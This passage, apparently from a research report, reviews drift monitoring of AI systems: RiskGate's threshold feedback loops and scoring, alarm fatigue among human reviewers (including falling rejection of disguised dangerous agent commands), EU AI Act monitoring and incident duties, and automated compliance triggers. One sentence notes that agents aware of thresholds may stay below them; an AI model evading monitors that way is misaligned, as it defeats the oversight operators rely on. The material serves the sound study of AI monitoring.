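Suppose 3% of a group's requests are suspicious, but a strict threshold blocks 9%. If the system counts every block as an anomaly, the group's record will show three times as many suspicious requests as the group made. Blocked requests produce no outcomes that could show they were harmless, so the error persists. The operator can correct the record by having people check a random sample of blocked requests and using the share they confirm as suspicious to adjust the count.

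Marín and Chaudhary don't measure how strong this loop is. But in their lending example, sparse data also delay the test for bias, which needs at least 30 applications from a group. The minority group submits 12% of applications, so the test cannot raise an alarm until the lender has received about 250 applications in total.

RiskGate's Viability Index is part of a second feedback loop. The index includes a drift margin, the unused share of the permitted range, which shrinks whenever the threshold becomes stricter. If the KL divergence stays at 0.040 bits while the threshold drops from 0.085 to 0.050, the drift margin falls from 0.53 to 0.20. With the other two margins at 0.92 and 0.83, the index falls from 0.71 to 0.54.

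RiskGate fits a trend line to the latest 50 index values. Twenty-five requests after the threshold changed, this line would reach zero in about 110 more requests, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. If the forecast time to zero is short enough, it triggers further tightening. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this distortion and accept it because it errs on the side of caution. But RiskGate's automatic controller can only tighten, so it cannot undo an unnecessary cut. Starting a new trend line after every threshold change would avoid the problem.

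RiskGate's threshold-learning algorithm can err in the other direction. It tries seven or eight candidate thresholds for each combination of channel and customer tier, and scores the resulting decisions:

| Decision | Request was an anomaly | Request was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Block | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| Allow | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Marín and Chaudhary present the penalties as cautious, but these penalties favour looser thresholds. If p is the probability that a request is an anomaly, the average penalty is 2 × (1 − p) for blocking and p for allowing. Blocking therefore has the lower average penalty only when p is above two thirds.

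Including the rewards for correct decisions lowers the break-even point to one half, which is still not cautious. If a missed fraud costs a bank $4,800 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $50, the bank should block any payment whose probability of fraud is above about 1%.

When anomalies are rare, blocking nothing can score higher than using a threshold that catches most of them. Suppose 1% of requests are anomalies, and a threshold catches 80% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless requests. It scores an average of 0.480 points per request, whereas blocking nothing scores 0.485. The problem gets worse if the system records unreported frauds as harmless requests, because each missed fraud then adds half a point instead of subtracting one. An operator should base the scores on the estimated cost of each kind of error.

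These calculations also assume that the monitored system does not adapt to the monitor. Kaptein and colleagues make this assumption about agents but call it fragile, since users or systems with information about the thresholds may stay below them.

### Alarm fatigue

Frequent alarms can make people less likely to respond to the ones that matter. The best evidence comes from hospitals and clinics. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% of them require no action, according to earlier research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored or disabled alarms.

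*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders that 112 primary care clinicians received between 2010 and 2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

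Clinicians with more visits or patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six new reminders also did not decline over the following months, which it would have done if clinicians had simply grown used to them. The number of reminders per visit and their repetition seem to have mattered more. The study was an observational comparison of clinicians, though, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision.

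A drift monitor that tests the latest 100 requests after every new request can raise dozens of alarms for a single change. Grouping these alarms into one case would spare reviewers most of the repetition.

Fatigue can also distort measurements that depend on human reviewers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In Anthropic's test with disguised dangerous commands, people blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, according to Hyrax. An operator who used human overrides as a drift signal would see them fall by about 70%, which could look like the agent becoming safer. Mixing in a few simulated requests that reviewers should reject would show whether the reviewers had changed.

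False-alarm limits should reflect how many alarms reviewers can handle. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj allow false alarms in 5% of windows for top-tier agents, 1% for the middle tier and 10% for the lowest. If none of the 17 agents in their simulation had changed, each round of checks would produce about one false alarm on average. Almost three quarters of these alarms would come from the seven lowest-tier agents, so reviewers would spend most of their time on the agents that could do the least harm.

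## What law and supervisory rules require when behaviour changes

The law sometimes determines what operators must do after a drift alarm. The EU's AI Act will require companies to monitor "high-risk" systems, such as those that score creditworthiness or filter job applications, and to act on what they find. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, but some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

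### When the EU duties apply

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In May 2026 Dussert reported a postponement to 2 December 2027 that still needed formal adoption, while a later paper by Paul and Nandy kept the August date. The postponement is now law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) came into force on 27 July 2026 and sets two dates:

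- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices

The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. It also reports that only one of the technical standards meant to spell out the high-risk requirements has appeared, the one on quality management.

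The start date for the monitoring duties is less clear. The new regulation postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but the rules on monitoring and incident reports, Articles 72 and 73, are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats them as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. This reading follows the wording of the start dates, but two other provisions weaken it. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in a postponed section. Article 111 also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. That wording currently exempts every high-risk system on sale.

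### From monitoring data to the risk assessment

*Article 72* (European Commission) requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data, which can come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The law firm CMS says the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

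The monitoring results go into the risk management system required by *Article 9* (European Commission). The provider first identifies foreseeable risks and estimates how serious they are. It must then evaluate other risks that the monitoring data reveal, and adopt measures against the risks it has identified. This is a legal version of the loop in which a drift signal updates the risk profile and the new profile leads to tighter requirements. For the advisory chatbot, the provider would have to consider what harm the extra hallucinations could do and whether existing controls were still adequate.

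Neither article specifies a drift statistic or a size of change that requires action. The nearest thing to a threshold is the accuracy that the provider of a high-risk system must state in the instructions for use. Article 15 requires the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. If monitoring shows that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend its use.

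The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. Providers of credit and recruitment systems will therefore have three months between that deadline and the start of their duties.

The 2026 regulation also affects monitoring for discrimination. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, an operator needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU law normally protects. The new Article 4a allows companies to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An operator who wants to compare this year's gap in error rates with next year's should therefore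 keep the totals for each group, without the personal records.

### Serious incidents

A drift signal is not in itself a serious incident. The Act uses that term for a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
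- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

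Drift monitoring can reveal an incident. In the earlier lending example, an agent's block rate for a minority group rose to 26 percentage points above the rate for everyone else. The combined figures could reveal unlawful discrimination that no single rejection would show. The provider might then have 15 days from when someone understood the figures to report it.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers may start by deleting a corrupted memory or restoring an old prompt, so the provider should first save the faulty version and its logs.

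Reports normally go to a national authority. Under the 2026 regulation, they go to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group of companies developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office also receives reports about systems built into very large online platforms. Exceptions apply in some sectors, including for certain systems that financial institutions provide.

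### Whether drift is a "substantial modification"

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *Article 43* (European Commission) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

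In their opening example, Paul and Nandy say an index rebuild isn't a substantial modification because the weights are unchanged. They later conclude only that index rebuilds and prompt edits don't clearly qualify, which is easier to defend because the definition concerns changes to an AI system, and the model is only one part of that system. *Recital 128* (European Commission), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives a new operating system as an example of a relevant change, and that needn't involve the weights either. An unplanned rebuild could therefore qualify if it made the chatbot too inaccurate to comply. SysArt's guide for companies, *Substantial modification AI system changes EU AI Act*, advises checking every model update, prompt change and retrieval adjustment against the definition.

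Whether drift counts as a modification is harder to decide when nobody has deliberately changed the system. On a narrow reading, a modification is something a person does to a system, so the frozen credit model in a recession would not count, because only the economy has changed. Dussert points out that an unmodified language model can produce non-compliant answers once people use it in ways that its evaluation didn't cover. So a system can stop complying without being modified, which is a good argument for continuous monitoring.

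The broad reading relies on Recital 128, which calls for a new assessment "whenever a change occurs which may affect the compliance" of the system, whoever or whatever caused the change. Article 43 also supports this reading. For systems that continue to learn after release, it excludes changes that the provider determined in advance from substantial modifications. This exception would be unnecessary if automatic changes could never be modifications. An automatic change that the provider did not determine in advance may therefore count as one, even though nobody made it deliberately.

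The text seems to support a position between the two. A change inside the system, such as newly learned weights, can count even if nobody intended it. An agent's stored memories may count too, because Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. A change in the users or the economy probably doesn't count, since the system itself is the same. But a recital can only help interpret the articles, and lawyers could reasonably disagree. Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the subject.

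When a supplier updates a model, the provider of a system that uses it may not know that the system has changed. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, consider a hiring tool built on another company's model. The tool's provider is responsible for its final compliance, but may lack the technical information to demonstrate it. Regular test prompts can give the provider some evidence of changes the supplier hasn't announced.

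If the Act already covers a system, the provider has to reassess the risk under Article 9 and correct any failure to comply, whether or not drift counts as a modification. If drift doesn't count, the provider would avoid only the formal conformity assessment.

Whether drift counts as a substantial modification matters more for older systems. Suppose a bank puts a credit model into service in November 2027, a month before the high-risk duties start. Article 111 exempts the model until its design changes significantly, which Recital 177 treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If drift doesn't count, the model could become far less accurate and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

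Providers can reduce the uncertainty by planning changes in advance. The chatbot's documentation could specify weekly index rebuilds, a test with the same 500 questions after each rebuild, and a maximum hallucination rate of 5%. A rebuild with a rate of 4.2% would be within the plan, but one with a rate of 7.1% would be outside it and need a new legal and technical review.

### General-purpose models

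The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must keep these models' technical documentation up to date, except for some that release open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. According to the European Parliament, these rules apply from August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026.

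The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how companies can meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a report on each model with systemic risk, including why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The code's examples include new capabilities from additional tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. If a planned change would require an update, the company must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

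Under this code, a change in use can trigger a new risk assessment even if the model stays the same. But the code doesn't specify a statistic for measuring drift, and signing it is voluntary. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". Unlike following an official EU standard, following a code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

### Other rules and standards

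The Federal Reserve's guidance, US medical-device rules, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and the European technical specification ETSI TS 104 008 cover systems after release. None sets a general numerical threshold for drift.

| Rule or standard | Binding? | What triggers action | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | New risks, non-compliance, serious incidents, substantial modifications | Mostly the provider |
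| EU code for general-purpose models | No, but it explains binding duties | Grounds to doubt that the risks are still acceptable | The provider |
| US bank guidance | No | Performance outside the expected range | The bank |
| US medical-device rules | Yes, though the FDA's guidance is not | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer, with FDA review |
| NIST framework | No | Results of the organisation's own monitoring | The organisation |
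| ETSI TS 104 008 | No | Findings from continuous audits | No triggers specific to language models |

The April 2026 bank guidance, which replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

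Under the guidance, a bank compares a model's outputs with real outcomes. If errors persistently fall outside the bank's own thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. This also applies to models from vendors, even though vendors may not share their code or data. If a bank considers a model too unimportant for full oversight, it should still watch for conditions that would make it important. A change in use can therefore bring a model under stricter oversight even if its accuracy is steady.

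KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, and that the agencies plan to request information about them. In November 2026, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) still described SR 11-7 as the basis of current practice. Its main argument is that periodic validation assumes a model stays stable between reviews, which is a poor assumption for a trading agent that retrains every month. That argument doesn't depend on which letter is in force.

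Aldridge and Krawciw also report that 88% of surveyed finance professionals had no working governance framework for agentic AI. The figure comes from a LinkedIn poll with self-selected respondents, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Their count of regulatory filings is better evidence. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 reported a formal governance policy, although others may have one they didn't mention.

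In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed tests.

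Such a plan covers changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital's patients change and an unmodified device becomes less accurate, the plan doesn't by itself require a response, although duties to report deaths and serious injuries still apply. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect and respond to drift.

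NIST's framework advises organisations to monitor AI systems in production and to have a way to switch them off. Paul and Nandy note that the framework deliberately doesn't specify technical methods. They describe ETSI TS 104 008 as a framework for continuous auditing that could suit changing systems. However, it is not one of the official EU standards that create a presumption of compliance.

### Turning the AI Act into automatic triggers

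In Governance-as-Code, Paul and Nandy translate the Act's high-risk requirements into 43 automated checks. Five signals can prompt a new look at a system's risks:

| Signal | Method | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | KL divergence of embeddings over a rolling 24 hours | Behaviour |
| Changed document collection | Comparison of hashes with the assessed version | A component |
| Changed prompt template | Version control | A component |
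| Changed adapter, a small add-on that fine-tunes the model | Record of adapter changes | A component |
| New capability | Monthly test prompts | Behaviour |

The response has three levels. The lowest is an automated robustness test within four hours. The middle level adds a manual review of the risk assessment within 48 hours. The highest, triggered by a new capability, is a full conformity reassessment, even if the Act would not require one.

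The component signals are fast because they don't depend on bad answers accumulating. But a hash changes even when someone corrects a single comma, so it can't show whether a change matters. The signals could also miss an outside supplier's model update unless the update altered the output embeddings or added a capability that the monthly tests covered.

The automatic test may also miss relevant changes in behaviour. Its robustness module uses hostile prompts, jailbreaks and attempts at deception, and a chatbot could resist these as well as before while its hallucination rate on ordinary questions doubled. An operator should therefore add the fixed domain questions to the four-hour test.

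For robustness, Paul and Nandy turn the Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level into a minimum pass rate:

minimum = max(floor, baseline − permitted decline)

If a provider documented a pass rate of 95%, permits a decline of three points and uses an industry floor of 90%, the minimum is 92%. Because the baseline is fixed, a series of small declines can't lower the standard. The provider chooses the permitted decline, however, and has to justify it. Few official standards exist yet, so the floor will usually come from a published benchmark.

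Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two real systems and compared the results with a manual audit. On the first system, the advisory chatbot, both methods found the same eight problems, but the automated checks took 18 hours of work and the audit took 72. Two of the problems concerned change over time, since neither the index rebuilds nor the prompt edits had led to a compliance review. The others included missing records of the model's randomness setting and a lack of bias tests.

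The hash comparison caught the first of the chatbot's three index rebuilds, which shows that it can detect a changed document collection, but the evidence of behavioural drift comes from the 500 fixed questions. The rise from 3.2% to 7.1% is probably real, because if the answers are independent, an unchanged chatbot would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 comparisons.

Faster detection could have prevented many errors. At 12,000 answers a day, the higher rate adds about 78 hallucinations in four hours and about 940 in 48 hours. Testing and review don't restrict the chatbot while they are under way, so an operator might also need a temporary control.

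The second system wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. Both methods found the same four problems, including a safety filter that blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims. None of the four involved a change over time, so this case provides no evidence about detecting drift. Paul and Nandy report no false-alarm rates for the five signals in either case and did not test whether the 4-hour and 48-hour responses reduce harm.

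They class three of the faults as liable to penalties. Two of these, the lack of human oversight and of continuous risk management, fall under the postponed high-risk duties. The third is the marketing system's failure to mark its output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The 2026 regulation gave providers of systems already on the market in August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to correct that fault.
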